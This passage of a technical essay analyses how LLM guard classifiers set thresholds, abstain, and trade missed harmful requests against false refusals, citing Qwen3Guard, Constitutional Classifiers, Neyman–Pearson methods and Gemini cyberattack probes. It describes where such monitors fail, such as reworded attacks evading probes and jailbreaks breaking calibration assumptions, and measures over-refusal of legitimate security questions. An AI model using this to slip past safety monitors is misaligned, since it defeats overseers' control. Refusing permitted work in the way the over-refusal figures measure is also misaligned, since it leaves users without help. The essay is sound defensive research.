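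Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for each class. The probabilities only need to be accurate near the two thresholds, because a request at 0.80 and one at 0.96 are both refused. *Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option* (Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues, 2008) introduces a training loss that concentrates on those regions. But a threshold of 1.5% is hard to apply accurately with guard models whose average calibration error is around 10%.

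A developer can instead choose two points on the ROC curve that minimise the total cost on test data. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) cites research that found this worked better than Chow's rule on real datasets. It also describes a version that limits the share of items the classifier can abstain on, which would be useful if people have to review those items.

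### Training a network to abstain

A network can also learn when to abstain. Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, added an abstain output to an image classifier's softmax. If a is the probability on that output, the loss on a training example is

L = (1 − a)ℓ + α log[1/(1 − a)]

Here, ℓ is the ordinary cross-entropy after rescaling the real classes' probabilities to add up to 1, and α sets the penalty for abstaining. For a given ℓ, the loss is lowest at a = 1 − α/ℓ, or at zero if ℓ is below α. If α is 0.3 and the rescaled probability of the true class is 0.9, ℓ is about 0.1 and the network shouldn't abstain. If that probability is 0.1 instead, ℓ is about 2.3 and the best value of a is 0.87.

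Thulasidasan and colleagues tested an abstain class on 5,000 training photos. They gave a tenth of the photos random labels and added a smudge to each of them. The network learned to abstain on most of the smudged test photos and on very few others. In a second test, they randomised the labels of all the monkey photos in the training set, and the network abstained on about 80% of the monkey photos in the test set. An ordinary network often mislabelled monkeys with over 90% confidence, so a confidence threshold would have missed those errors.

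Even so, the abstain output did only slightly better than a confidence threshold in the monkey test. In the smudge test, the two had almost the same trade-off between accuracy and the share of photos they classified.

The penalty α also isn't the cost of abstaining in Chow's rule, because ordinary cross-entropy treats both kinds of error alike. For example, if 5% of the requests in a group that the network can't tell apart are hazardous, the lowest possible average ℓ is about 0.20. Once the network has learned the right probabilities, it won't abstain on these requests if α is 0.3. Under Chow's rule with a miss cost of 20, it should abstain. To account for that miss cost, the developer would need to give the hazardous examples a larger weight.

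With a fixed α, the network eventually abstains on everything or on nothing. If α is close to zero, the network can avoid nearly all of the loss by always abstaining, and then it stops learning. Otherwise, it keeps learning the real classes while it abstains, until it has memorised the random labels too. Then ℓ drops below α, and the network stops abstaining. Class weights can also lose their effect as a network memorises its training data.

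To prevent permanent abstention, Thulasidasan and colleagues trained for 20 epochs without the abstain option, then introduced it with a small α that they gradually raised. The network can still end up abstaining too little. In the smudge test, it abstained on about 10% of the training photos, the correct share, between epochs 120 and 150, but it began memorising labels after they lowered the learning rate at epoch 160. They therefore recommend using validation data to decide when to stop training.

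Abstention can also be used to clean training data. When 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10 were random, removing the examples on which the network abstained and training a new network raised accuracy from 88.9% to 92.9%. This would be risky for a harm classifier, since correctly labelled near-misses are also hard to fit and might be removed too.

### Safe, controversial and unsafe

Some guard models learn an intermediate class from labelled examples instead. *AEGIS* (2024), which describes a dataset and guard models from Nvidia, introduced a "Needs Caution" label so that ambiguous requests wouldn't automatically count as unsafe. Nvidia released a defensive guard that treats the label as unsafe and a permissive one that treats it as safe. In its successor, *Aegis2.0* (2025), annotators could choose the label when they were unsure or had too little context, and the label counted as safe in all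 the experiments.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a guard model that labels content as safe, controversial or unsafe. Controversial content is harmful in some contexts, or under some policies, but not others. The model treats it as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

The researchers had few examples of controversial content, so they used disagreements between models to find more. They split 1.19 million training examples into two halves. On each half, they trained one strict model and one loose model by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. Both models then labelled the other half, and the researchers labelled any example on which the two disagreed as controversial. Their report contradicts itself about the ratio, saying that more safe examples make a model more permissive but also that the strict model had more of them. Finally,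 the researchers used a larger model to help correct errors in the labels.

Changing the ratio of safe to unsafe training examples has much the same effect as moving a threshold, so "controversial" roughly means that an item's score falls between two thresholds. If one model were trained on twice as many unsafe examples as safe ones and the other on the reverse, the controversial items would be those with a probability between 1/3 and 2/3 on balanced data. The label measures how unsure a model is, which isn't quite the same as how much reasonable people disagree. A badly worded but innocent question could get the same label as one that some companies allow and others forbid.

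The largest Qwen3Guard model, with 8 billion parameters, got these F1 scores on English prompts. The last row averages the seven scores above it.

| Benchmark | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
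| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 |

Strict mode flags everything that loose mode flags, plus the controversial prompts, so its recall is at least as high, but its precision is usually lower. The report shows precision and recall only in a plot for a few benchmarks, but some of the differences can be inferred from the F1 scores. All 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests are unsafe, so precision is 100% in both modes, and the scores imply a recall of 99% in strict mode and 95% in loose mode. On Aegis, the drop in F1 means that loose mode misses at least 16% of the unsafe prompts that strict mode catches. On ToxicChat, strict mode produces at least 48 more false positives than loose mode for every 100 unsafe prompts caught.

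The researchers attribute these differences to the benchmarks' policies on borderline prompts, which are permissive in ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation and strict in Aegis. Qwen3Guard's reported average of 90.0 uses the better mode for each benchmark. Either mode alone averages slightly less than the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an earlier guard with two labels. A developer could choose a mode using a labelled sample of their own traffic, but would have to collect one first.

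The researchers also trained a 4-billion-parameter version without the controversial label. It scored 71.1 on ToxicChat and 86.1 on Aegis, while the version with the label scored 80.9 on ToxicChat in loose mode and 90.9 on Aegis in strict mode. This comparison gives the three-label guard two operating points and the two-label guard only one. A fairer test would also try two thresholds on the two-label guard's probabilities, and I suspect that would close much of the gap.

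The effect of loose mode also varies widely by language. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts, the F1 score for English falls from 92.1 in strict mode to 74.8 in loose mode, while for Arabic it falls from 88.4 to 43.5. Loose mode must therefore miss more than half of the unsafe Arabic prompts that strict mode catches. A developer who chose loose mode after testing only in English would get a much more permissive system in Arabic.

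### Naming the harmless topics

A developer can also describe borderline requests in the training data without giving the classifier an extra output. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Constitutional Classifiers* for a classifier that detects chemical weapons requests. Their system preceded Cunningham and colleagues'. They wrote lists of forbidden and permitted topics, which they call a constitution, and had a language model generate requests and answers for each topic. The classifier learned only two labels, harmful and harmless.

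The permitted list covers harmless chemistry, such as baking, fireworks and school experiments, and ordinary topics, such as gardening and essay writing. It also includes harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID or running a phishing scam. Those requests count as harmless for this classifier, so the main model's own training or another classifier has to handle them.

If all the harmless examples were ordinary conversations, the classifier could get most of them right with crude rules, such as flagging all chemistry or anything that sounds criminal. The harmless chemistry makes the first rule fail, and the fake IDs make the second fail. Some ordinary topics also reuse words from the forbidden list, so the classifier can't rely on the words alone. For example, purifying and concentrating a chemical agent are forbidden, but purifying natural gas and increasing your concentration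 at work are permitted.

When Sharma and colleagues removed the examples generated from the permitted list but kept a fixed pool of other harmless text, the classifier stopped far fewer attacks. They report that including the list improved robustness by over 40%. Harmless examples can reduce misses here because the researchers set thresholds to keep false positives below fixed limits. A classifier that flags text about baking as text about weapons needs a higher threshold to stay within those limits, so it misses more attacks.

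Removing any one of the three parts also made the classifier worse. No single part mattered most for both the classifier that reads requests and the one that reads answers. Part of the loss may come from having less training data, which lowered performance in the other tests.

In preliminary experiments, the researchers also reduced false positives by finding topics that an earlier classifier had refused too often, adding them to the permitted list and retraining. However, they left out supposedly benign examples from an automated attack generator because their close resemblance to the forbidden topics made the labels noisy. A three-label guard could classify such examples as controversial, but the developer would still have to decide how to handle similar requests from real users.

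### An "other" class

Many classifiers also have an "other" class for inputs that the listed classes don't cover. In a harm classifier, "other" could mean an unlisted kind of harm or an unfamiliar request. In Aegis2.0, it means a harm outside the listed categories, and annotators use "Needs Caution" if they can't decide between "safe" and "other". The developer has to define "other" before assigning misclassification costs, because an unlisted harm might call for a refusal while an unfamiliar topic usually doesn't.

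If "other" includes everything harmless, it will be far larger than the remaining classes. *Auxiliary Learning as a step towards Artificial General Intelligence* (Jose, 2022), a student project, tested this on a small scale by adding an "Others" class to a classifier of cats and dogs, using photos from 875 unrelated categories. The training set had about 10,000 cats, 10,000 dogs and 87,500 others, so a classifier that always answered "Others" would have been 81.4% accurate.

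| Classifier | Accuracy | Cat recall | Dog recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs only | 90.9% | 94% | 88% |
| With "Others" | 95.9% | 85% | 83% |
| With "Others" and class weights | 94.8% | 77% | 76% |

Accuracy rose because most of the test photos were now easy "Others", but the classifier became worse at finding cats and dogs. If cats and dogs were the hazards, the developer would see higher overall accuracy but more missed hazards. The class imbalance explains some of the missed cats and dogs. Suppose a blurry photo would have odds of 5 to 1 in favour of cat over "Others" if the classes were the same size. With 8.75 times as many "Others" as cats, the odds become 5 to 8.75, and the classifier picks "Others".

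Recall on cats and dogs fell further with the class weights, which should have raised it. Jose doesn't explain the drop, and one run isn't enough to tell whether it was chance. As with sacrificial classes, a harm classifier would be safer using a threshold on the hazard's probability than picking the most likely class.

An "other" class also doesn't guarantee that a classifier will recognise something new. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for items that fall between known classes, from novelty rejection, for items unlike the training data. Jose's test photos came from the same 875 categories as the training photos, so they didn't test novelty rejection. A new jailbreak may resemble nothing in the "other" class, and the classifier could confidently put it in any class.

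To handle one kind of unfamiliar request, Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to block attempts to set up a code or cipher, whatever the message inside. This will block some harmless puzzles, but the classifier can stop an encoded message without having to decode it.

### What happens after the classifier abstains

An intermediate class only postpones the decision unless the next step is a better judge or an action that does less harm if it is wrong. Nvidia's *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a video generation system that uses the defensive version of the AEGIS guard, which treats the intermediate label as unsafe. If the guard classifies a prompt as unsafe, the user gets an error message instead of a video, so borderline prompts are refused too.

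With the costs from the first example, always refusing the undecided requests is the same as using a threshold of 1.5%, and always answering them is the same as using 70%. Both are worse than the ordinary threshold of 4.8%. Tossing a coin doesn't help either, because its expected cost is the average of the expected costs of answering and refusing, which is never below the lower of the two.

The 0.3 in Chow's rule therefore has to include any mistakes made after the classifier abstains. Suppose a second judge costs 0.05 per request, misses 5% of the hazardous requests it sees and refuses 10% of the harmless ones. The expected cost of abstaining is then

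0.05 + 0.05 × 20p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.15 + 0.9p

The developer should answer when p is below about 0.8%, refuse when it is above about 45%, and use the second judge in between. A fallback model could also make abstaining worthwhile if its answers are useful to harmless users but much less useful to attackers.

A second judge helps most when it has information the first one lacked. The Qwen researchers suggest that some benchmarks let borderline prompts through on the assumption that the main model will respond safely, while others block them. A developer who lets such prompts through can check the answer before the user sees it. Strict and loose modes also tend to differ less on answers than on prompts. On BeaverTails, a set of answers to risky questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 scores in the two modes were 86.6 and 85.5. But the second judge would need information about the user,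 such as their earlier requests or where they work, to tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker who asks the same question.

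## Fixing a ceiling on missed detections of one hazard

A developer may have no idea whether missing a request about biological weapons is 20,000 or 20 million times as bad as a false refusal, but may still be willing to say that the classifier should miss at most 1% of such requests. The developer then wants the classifier with the fewest false positives among those that meet this ceiling. Statisticians call this Neyman–Pearson classification. With a ceiling of α, the problem is to

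minimise the false-positive rate, subject to a missed-detection rate of at most α

The missed-detection and false-refusal rates are each measured within one class, so the developer doesn't need the costs or the base rate that the expected-cost rule requires. However, checking the ceiling requires held-out hazardous examples, which can be just as hard to obtain when the hazard is rare.

### Choosing the threshold from held-out examples

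The obvious method, setting the threshold so that the classifier misses 5% of a held-out sample of hazardous requests, breaks a 5% ceiling on future requests about half the time, because the sample is about as likely to be slightly easier than those requests as slightly harder. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried this method on 1,000 simulated datasets, and the true error rate was above 5% in about half of them. Cross-validation did no better.

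Their alternative, the umbrella algorithm, works with any classifier that outputs a score. The developer randomly splits the hazardous examples in half and trains the classifier on one half together with the harmless examples. The developer then uses the classifier to score the n examples in the other half and sorts the scores. A threshold at the lowest score catches all n examples, while one at the third-lowest misses two. A higher threshold reduces false positives but makes it more likely that the true miss rate is above α.

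If the developer places the threshold so that m of the n held-out examples fall below it, the probability of breaking the ceiling is at most

Σᵢ₌₀ᵐ C(n,i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. This is the probability that a classifier with a miss rate of exactly α would miss m or fewer of the n examples. The developer chooses the largest m that keeps it at or below δ, the risk of breaking the ceiling that they are willing to accept.

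The algorithm has also been useful for text, as in *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018), which combines it with logistic regression, random forests and other standard classifiers.

### How many hazardous examples this takes

The safest threshold the algorithm can choose is the lowest held-out score. Even this breaks the ceiling if the sample happens to contain none of the hardest requests. Consider the share α of all hazardous requests with the lowest scores. Each held-out example has a probability of 1 − α of falling outside this group, so all n fall outside it with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. The developer needs

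(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, which gives n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), a 5% ceiling requires 59 held-out hazardous examples, a 1% ceiling requires 299 and a 0.1% ceiling requires 2,995. Dividing the ceiling by ten multiplies the sample by about ten. If the developer splits the hazardous examples evenly between training and held-out data, they need twice as many in total.

These are the smallest samples that work, and they lead to a very cautious threshold. With 59 examples, the classifier has to catch every one, and its true miss rate will average about 1.7%, far below the 5% ceiling. With 93 examples, it can miss one. With 1,000, it can miss 38, and its true miss rate will average 3.9%.

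The extra caution raises the false-positive rate. In the simulation by Tong and colleagues, the two classes' scores follow bell curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart. A miss rate of exactly 5% would then give a false-positive rate of 36%. At a miss rate of 3.9% it is 41%, and at 1.7% it is 55%. A developer with 59 held-out examples would therefore refuse many more harmless requests than one with 1,000, with the same classifier and the same ceiling.

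Tong and colleagues used real data on whether a state-led mass killing would begin in the following year. Only 60 of the 6,365 observations were followed by a mass killing. Holding out half of those 60 leaves 30, so the lowest ceiling the algorithm can guarantee is 7.4%, even at 90% confidence. They suggest a ceiling of 20% for users who can tolerate a false-alarm rate of up to 40%. Real attempts to get help with a biological weapon are probably at least as scarce in a developer's records.

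Some users accept weaker guarantees. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defaults to a 10% ceiling and a 10% risk of exceeding it, which requires only 22 examples.

### Ceilings on several classes

A developer might want separate ceilings for biological weapons, chemical weapons and false refusals of near-misses. Tian and Feng (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, handle such cases by turning the ceilings back into costs. If R_k is the error rate on class k, the problem is to

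minimise Σₖ w_k R_k, subject to R_k ≤ α_k for each class with a ceiling

The weights w_k say how much the developer cares about each class's errors, apart from any ceiling. For each ceiling, the method adds a penalty of λ_k(R_k − α_k) to the total, where λ_k is a multiplier of zero or more. For given multipliers, the best classifier multiplies each class's posterior by a cost and picks the class with the highest product. The cost is

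c_k = (w_k + λ_k)/π_k

where π_k is the class's share of the data and λ_k is zero for a class without a ceiling.

Suppose the data are 10% hazard, 40% near-miss and 50% ordinary. The developer sets a ceiling on missed detections of the hazard instead of giving it a weight, and gives the other two classes weights of one half each. If the hazard's multiplier is 2, dividing the multiplier and the two weights by their classes' shares of the data gives costs of 20, 1.25 and 1. For a request with posteriors of 0.06, 0.80 and 0.14, multiplying each posterior by its cost gives 1.2, 1.0 and 0.14. The hazard's product is the largest, so the classifier labels the request hazardous.

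To find the multipliers, the algorithm calculates the lowest total any classifier could reach with a given set of multipliers, then searches for the set that maximizes this minimum. If the classifier misses more of the hazard than the ceiling allows, a larger multiplier raises the total, so the search increases it. If a class would stay below its ceiling without a penalty, its multiplier drops to zero.

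The multiplier measures how fast the other errors would fall if the developer relaxed the ceiling, so it also gives the cost of a miss relative to a false positive that the ceiling implies. In the earlier example of a million requests, the lower threshold added 0.625 percentage points of false positives for each point of misses it removed. With a multiplier of 0.625 and one hazardous request in 10,000, the formula gives a miss a cost about 6,250 times that of a false positive, the same ratio as before.

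### When the ceilings are impossible

A system that can only answer or refuse can meet any set of ceilings on missed hazards by refusing everything. The ceilings can conflict when the developer also limits errors on harmless classes.

Suppose a classifier can't distinguish the hazard from near-misses at all, and the developer wants at most 1% errors on the hazard and 5% on near-misses. The two error rates always add up to at least 100%, so if both multipliers are 2, the penalties add up to at least 2 × (1 − 0.06) = 1.88. If the weights add up to 1, a classifier that met both ceilings would have a weighted error of at most 1 and penalties of zero or less, so the total of the two couldn't exceed 1. Here the total is at least 1.88 for any classifier, so none can meet both ceilings. Tian and Feng's method detects an impossible set of ceilings this way.

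In practice, the method works with estimates, so it can also give this warning when there is too little data. In an experiment with 302 people, Tian and Feng set ceilings of 10% for people without dementia and 2% for those with Alzheimer's disease, and one version of the method often reported that the ceilings were impossible. Creating synthetic patients by interpolating between similar real ones fixed this, and every version then kept to the ceilings. But promising a 2% ceiling at 95% confidence takes 149 held-out examples. These must be real patients, although synthetic ones can help with training, and the dataset had only 89 people with Alzheimer's.

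### Which classes pay for the ceilings

Tian and Feng also classified 6,435 satellite image patches by type of ground. They set ceilings for three of the six classes and minimised the average error over all six. They trained four kinds of classifier on a tenth of the data, with and without ceilings, and repeated this 500 times.

| Class | Patches | Ceiling | Ordinary classifiers that met it | Result with ceilings |
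|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey soil | 1,358 | 15% | All four | Errors rose, but stayed around the ceiling or below |
| Damp grey soil | 626 | 20% | None | Around the ceiling |
| Soil with stubble | 707 | 10% | Two | Around the ceiling |
| Red soil, cotton, very damp grey soil | 3,744 | None | – | No ceiling to meet |

The average error over all six classes rose only a little. The ordinary classifiers had been more accurate on grey soil than its ceiling required, so the method could allow more errors there to reduce errors on the other two classes. In a harm classifier, this could mean accepting more misses of a minor harm to reduce misses of a serious one.

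When there is no such slack, errors increase in the classes without ceilings. In a simulation with three classes, Tian and Feng set error ceilings of 5% and 1% on two of them, and errors on the third increased. If a developer sets ceilings for the hazard and for ordinary requests but not for near-misses, errors on near-misses can increase in the same way.

Their method has a weaker guarantee than the umbrella algorithm. It keeps errors close to the ceilings, and closer with more data, but doesn't give a 95% probability of staying below them. One version uses the same data to train the classifier and to find the multipliers. With random forests, this version exceeded a ceiling on a dataset of dried beans, probably because of overfitting. The other version holds out half the data for finding the multipliers, which is more reliable for flexible models but needs more data. Holding out data is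 the safer choice for a large neural network.

A developer can also put a ceiling on one kind of mislabeling. If the system refuses both biological and chemical weapons requests, mistaking the first for the second still leads to a refusal. A ceiling on all errors for biological weapons would count that mistake, and the classifier would produce more false positives to avoid it. The developer should instead limit how often the classifier labels a biological weapons request as near-miss or ordinary.

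### What a zero-miss threshold costs

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, compared two thresholds on guards that they built from three language models. They tested the guards on 100 harmful and 100 harmless items from ToxiGen, a dataset of hateful and innocuous text. One threshold maximises Youden's index, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. The other is the lowest score of any harmful test item, so it misses none of them. Their published precision and recall imply these counts:

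| Guard | Misses at Youden threshold | False positives at Youden threshold | Misses at zero-miss threshold | False positives at zero-miss threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 14 | 6 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-2 | 15 | 25 | 0 | 83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

For BERT, catching the last 14 harmful items added 53 false positives, or almost four for each item. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, the same change would add about 38,000 false positives for each extra catch. Llama had a much better curve, and the same threshold satisfied both criteria. Using a better model therefore improved the trade-off here more than any choice of threshold could have for the two older models.

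Youden's index gives a one-point increase in the miss rate the same weight as a one-point increase in the false positive rate. At a base rate of one in 10,000, this makes each miss count as 9,999 times as bad as each false positive. Even the more permissive threshold in this comparison suits only a developer who is very worried about misses.

The zero-miss threshold is the one the umbrella algorithm would choose if it allowed no misses. With 100 examples, it supports only the claim that the true miss rate is below about 3%, at 95% confidence. When Kezins and colleagues ran the guards on all 10,000 harmful items in their collection, each guard scored some of them below its zero-miss threshold. Llama's threshold was 0.80, but its lowest score for a harmful item was 0.003.

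In one of the odd items, the prompt is a list of sexist remarks and the answer is an irrelevant comment about news articles from Philadelphia. If such an item had been among the 100 test items, it would have lowered the threshold almost to zero, and the guard would have flagged nearly everything. A single wrong label can have the same effect. A larger sample makes the threshold less sensitive to any one item because the umbrella algorithm can then allow a few misses.

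### Guards without a usable score

Many companies use a general-purpose language model as a guard by giving it written instructions and asking for a verdict. The model may return only "block" or "allow", so there is no threshold to adjust. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, search for better instructions instead. They generate many versions, test each on held-out attacks, and keep those whose miss rate is below the ceiling with high confidence. Of these, they choose the one that lets the most harmless requests through. If no version passes, the method selects none.

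Testing many versions makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so each has to meet a stricter standard. With 20 versions and an overall risk of 5%, each can have only a 0.25% risk of passing wrongly. Showing that a version misses no more than 5% of attacks then takes 117 held-out attacks with no misses, about twice the 59 needed when testing only one version.

Their second method uses the results to write new instructions that block attacks a version missed or admit harmless requests it wrongly blocked. To keep the held-out attacks from becoming training data, the procedure takes the examples for rewriting only from separate training data. It first estimates each version's miss rate on the training data and rejects poor versions without using the held-out attacks. For the remaining versions, it checks the estimate against the held-out attacks. If they support the estimate, it reveals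 only that; if they don't, it reveals a rounded figure. Each failed check uses up part of a fixed budget, and the search stops when the budget runs out. A developer who instead reads the held-out misses and retrains the classifier to fix them needs a fresh set of hazardous examples.

Jawad and colleagues tested the selected instructions on four datasets of attacks, such as attempts to extract confidential information. They report that the instructions consistently kept missed detections within the ceiling on new examples. Looser ceilings let more harmless requests through.

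A guard's scores can also be too coarse for the developer to adjust the threshold finely. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked language models to score emails for phishing and got only 10 or 11 different values, which allows about that many thresholds. They put the ceiling on false positives instead of misses. For Claude Sonnet 4, this reduced the false-positive rate from 4% to 0.8% but raised the miss rate from 6.2% to 12.5%. Cunningham and colleagues also limited false positives instead of misses when they fixed refusals at 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

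### A ceiling that holds on average

Conformal risk control is a related method that needs fewer examples but makes a weaker promise. If the only loss is a missed detection, the developer picks the highest threshold for which

(m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where m is again the number of misses among n held-out hazardous examples. The extra 1 stands for the next hazardous request, which the rule treats as a miss to be safe. With 19 held-out examples and a threshold at the lowest score, the next request is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. It therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring lowest and getting through.

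This rule meets a 5% ceiling with 19 examples instead of 59. It needs 99 examples for a 1% ceiling and 999 for a 0.1% ceiling. But the 5% is an average over all the samples the developer might have drawn. With 19 examples, there is a 38% chance that the true miss rate is above 5%. With 1,000 examples, the rule allows 49 misses where the umbrella algorithm allows 38, and the true rate is above 5% nearly half the time. For a hazard such as biological weapons, the umbrella algorithm's guarantee seems more useful, because the developer deploys only one classifier and its actual miss rate matters more than the average.

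*Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) points out that such methods make no assumption about the shape of the data and can be added after training, and cites work applying them to models available only through an API. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applies conformal risk control to tool calls, the instructions a language model sends to other software, and gives each kind of field its own threshold and ceiling. Separate thresholds and ceilings make sense for hazards too. If a developer has 900 held-out hacking requests and 100 about biological weapons, a classifier that catches every hacking request could miss half of the biological ones and still have a combined miss rate of 5%.

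The choice of held-out examples also changes what the ceiling limits. The calibration data in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* include clean items as well as violations, so its ceiling applies to missed violations as a share of all items. If a developer used this measure on real traffic where one request in 10,000 is hazardous, a harm classifier could meet a 1% ceiling by letting everything through. To limit the share of hazardous requests missed, the developer has to calibrate on hazardous requests alone.

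### What the guarantee assumes

All these guarantees assume that future hazardous requests resemble the held-out ones. The umbrella algorithm requires the held-out examples to be independent draws from the same source as future requests, and conformal risk control makes the slightly weaker assumption that the order of the examples and future requests doesn't matter. Attackers break both assumptions by rewording blocked requests, so a classifier might miss 1% of the developer's held-out requests but nearly all of those from an attacker who has found a reliable jailbreak.

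The examples must also be independent. A developer who needs 2,995 hazardous requests might write 30 and ask a language model for 100 versions of each. If the classifier treats all versions of a request alike, the sample contains little more information than the original 30 requests, which are too few to support even a 5% ceiling.

A guarantee applies only to the exact classifier and threshold that the developer tested. In *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs*, Hagbe, Gounou and Zimé (2026) required at least 95% recall on damaged crops when choosing between versions of a classifier during training. The chosen system's recall was 97.4% at a threshold of 0.5, but only 92.9% at 0.6.

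Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee doesn't limit false refusals. A classifier that gives every request a random score can satisfy a 5% ceiling. With 59 held-out hazardous examples, its threshold would be the lowest of their 59 scores, and it would flag about 98% of harmless requests on average.

Accounting for the ceiling during training can reduce false positives. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) includes the calibration step in the training of a network that marks tumours in medical images, so the network learns to perform well at the threshold it will use. Both this method and ordinary training followed by calibration kept missed tumour areas at the chosen ceiling on average, but the new method produced 23% to 42% fewer false positives on average, depending on the ceiling.

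## Where the errors fall in measured harm classifiers

Most of the error rates so far were invented or came from classifiers of digits, photos and soil. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026), from Google DeepMind, gives detailed error rates for classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its findings informed the classifiers that Google runs on Gemini, its main language model.

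Cyberattack requests are hard to classify because they look much like defensive security questions, which are common and valuable. They also look somewhat like ordinary coding questions, which are even more common. Kramár and colleagues measured false positives separately for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and for ordinary requests, which few other researchers have done.

### How the Gemini probe works

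The classifiers are probes, like the part of Cunningham and colleagues' system that uses the least compute. Each probe takes activations from a layer halfway through the main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and passes each token's activations through a small neural network. It then combines the results for all the tokens into one score.

The simplest way to combine token scores is to average them, but this fails on long prompts. A harmful request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 makes up one part in 9,000 of the average. A linear probe that used the average missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. Taking the highest-scoring token instead causes false positives on long prompts, presumably because a few of the 900,000 tokens will score high by chance. One probe of this kind caught every long attack but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

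The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments is a compromise. For each run of ten tokens ending at token t, it computes a weighted average

v̄ₜ = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ

where vⱼ is the token's score for harm and αⱼ is a learned weight for how much that token should count. The probe's output depends on the highest average anywhere in the prompt. It missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, although the researchers had trained it only on short ones.

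Training used ordinary cross-entropy with no class weights. The breakdown of the training data lists 1,928 short attacks, 41 attacks spread over several turns, and 1,206 ordinary requests. The data reportedly also included near-misses, but the breakdown doesn't list them separately.

### What the weights imply

Kramár and colleagues applied their error weights after training. They chose a threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates on validation data, with a weight of 5 for missed attacks, 2 for flagged near-misses and 50 for flagged ordinary requests. They also trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest weighted error.

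These weights seem to say that a false positive on an ordinary request is ten times as bad as a missed attack. But they multiply rates, and the two rates apply to groups of very different sizes. With base rate π, missed-detection rate m and false-positive rate f, the expected cost per request is

π·m·c_FN + (1 − π)·f·c_FP

Minimising this gives the same threshold as minimising 5m + 50f if the two costs are in the ratio

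c_FN / c_FP = 0.1 × (1 − π)/π

Under the weights Kramár and colleagues use, a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false positive if one request in 10,000 is an attack, and about 100 times as bad if one in 1,000 is. They don't give a base rate, so the weights alone don't determine the ratio.

Under these weights, lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as each percentage point cut from the miss rate adds less than a tenth of a point to the false positive rate. In a million requests with 100 attacks, that means accepting up to about 1,000 more false positives to catch one more attack. In the earlier invented example, the lower threshold added over 6,000 false positives for each extra attack caught, so it would not be worthwhile.

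Kramár and colleagues consider it acceptable to flag near-misses occasionally, and a weight of 2 on near-misses against 50 on ordinary requests seems to reflect that. But a single refusal counts for more in a smaller group, because each request is a larger share of that group. If near-misses are 1% of harmless traffic, refusing one counts as about four times as bad as refusing an ordinary request. If they are 5%, refusing one counts as about three-quarters as bad. The two are equal when near-misses are just under 4% of harmless traffic.

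In practice, the weight on near-misses did not affect the threshold. According to the study's list of datasets, the validation data contained only ordinary requests and short attacks, so near-misses affected only the final test score. A developer who copied this procedure could therefore choose a threshold that flags many security researchers.

### The same misses with different false positives

Kramár and colleagues compared the probe with three Gemini models prompted to judge each request. The last column shows results for attacks that another model had reworded, a form of automated red-teaming.

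| Classifier | Ordinary requests flagged | Near-miss requests flagged | Near-miss conversations flagged | Short attacks missed | Reworded attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.71% | 11.48% | 8.58% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.09% | 19.67% | 8.58% | 20.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.71% | 13.11% | 16.01% | 33.87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 25.50% | 14.75% | 11.37% | 41.76% |

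The probe flagged near-miss requests at about ten times the rate of ordinary ones. In a million requests, of which 100 are attacks and 5% are near-misses, it would flag about 6,650 ordinary requests and 3,350 near-misses, so near-misses would make up about a third of the false positives.

The probe and Flash missed the same share of short attacks, but Flash wrongly flagged less than half as many ordinary requests as the probe and twice as many near-misses. Flash would refuse fewer harmless requests overall only if near-misses made up less than about 5% of traffic. A service for the general public and one for security firms could therefore reasonably choose different classifiers.

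Two classifiers can also have the same false-positive rate on ordinary requests but very different rates on near-miss requests. The probe and Flash Lite both flagged 0.7% of ordinary requests, but Flash Lite flagged nearly four times as many near-miss requests as the probe did.

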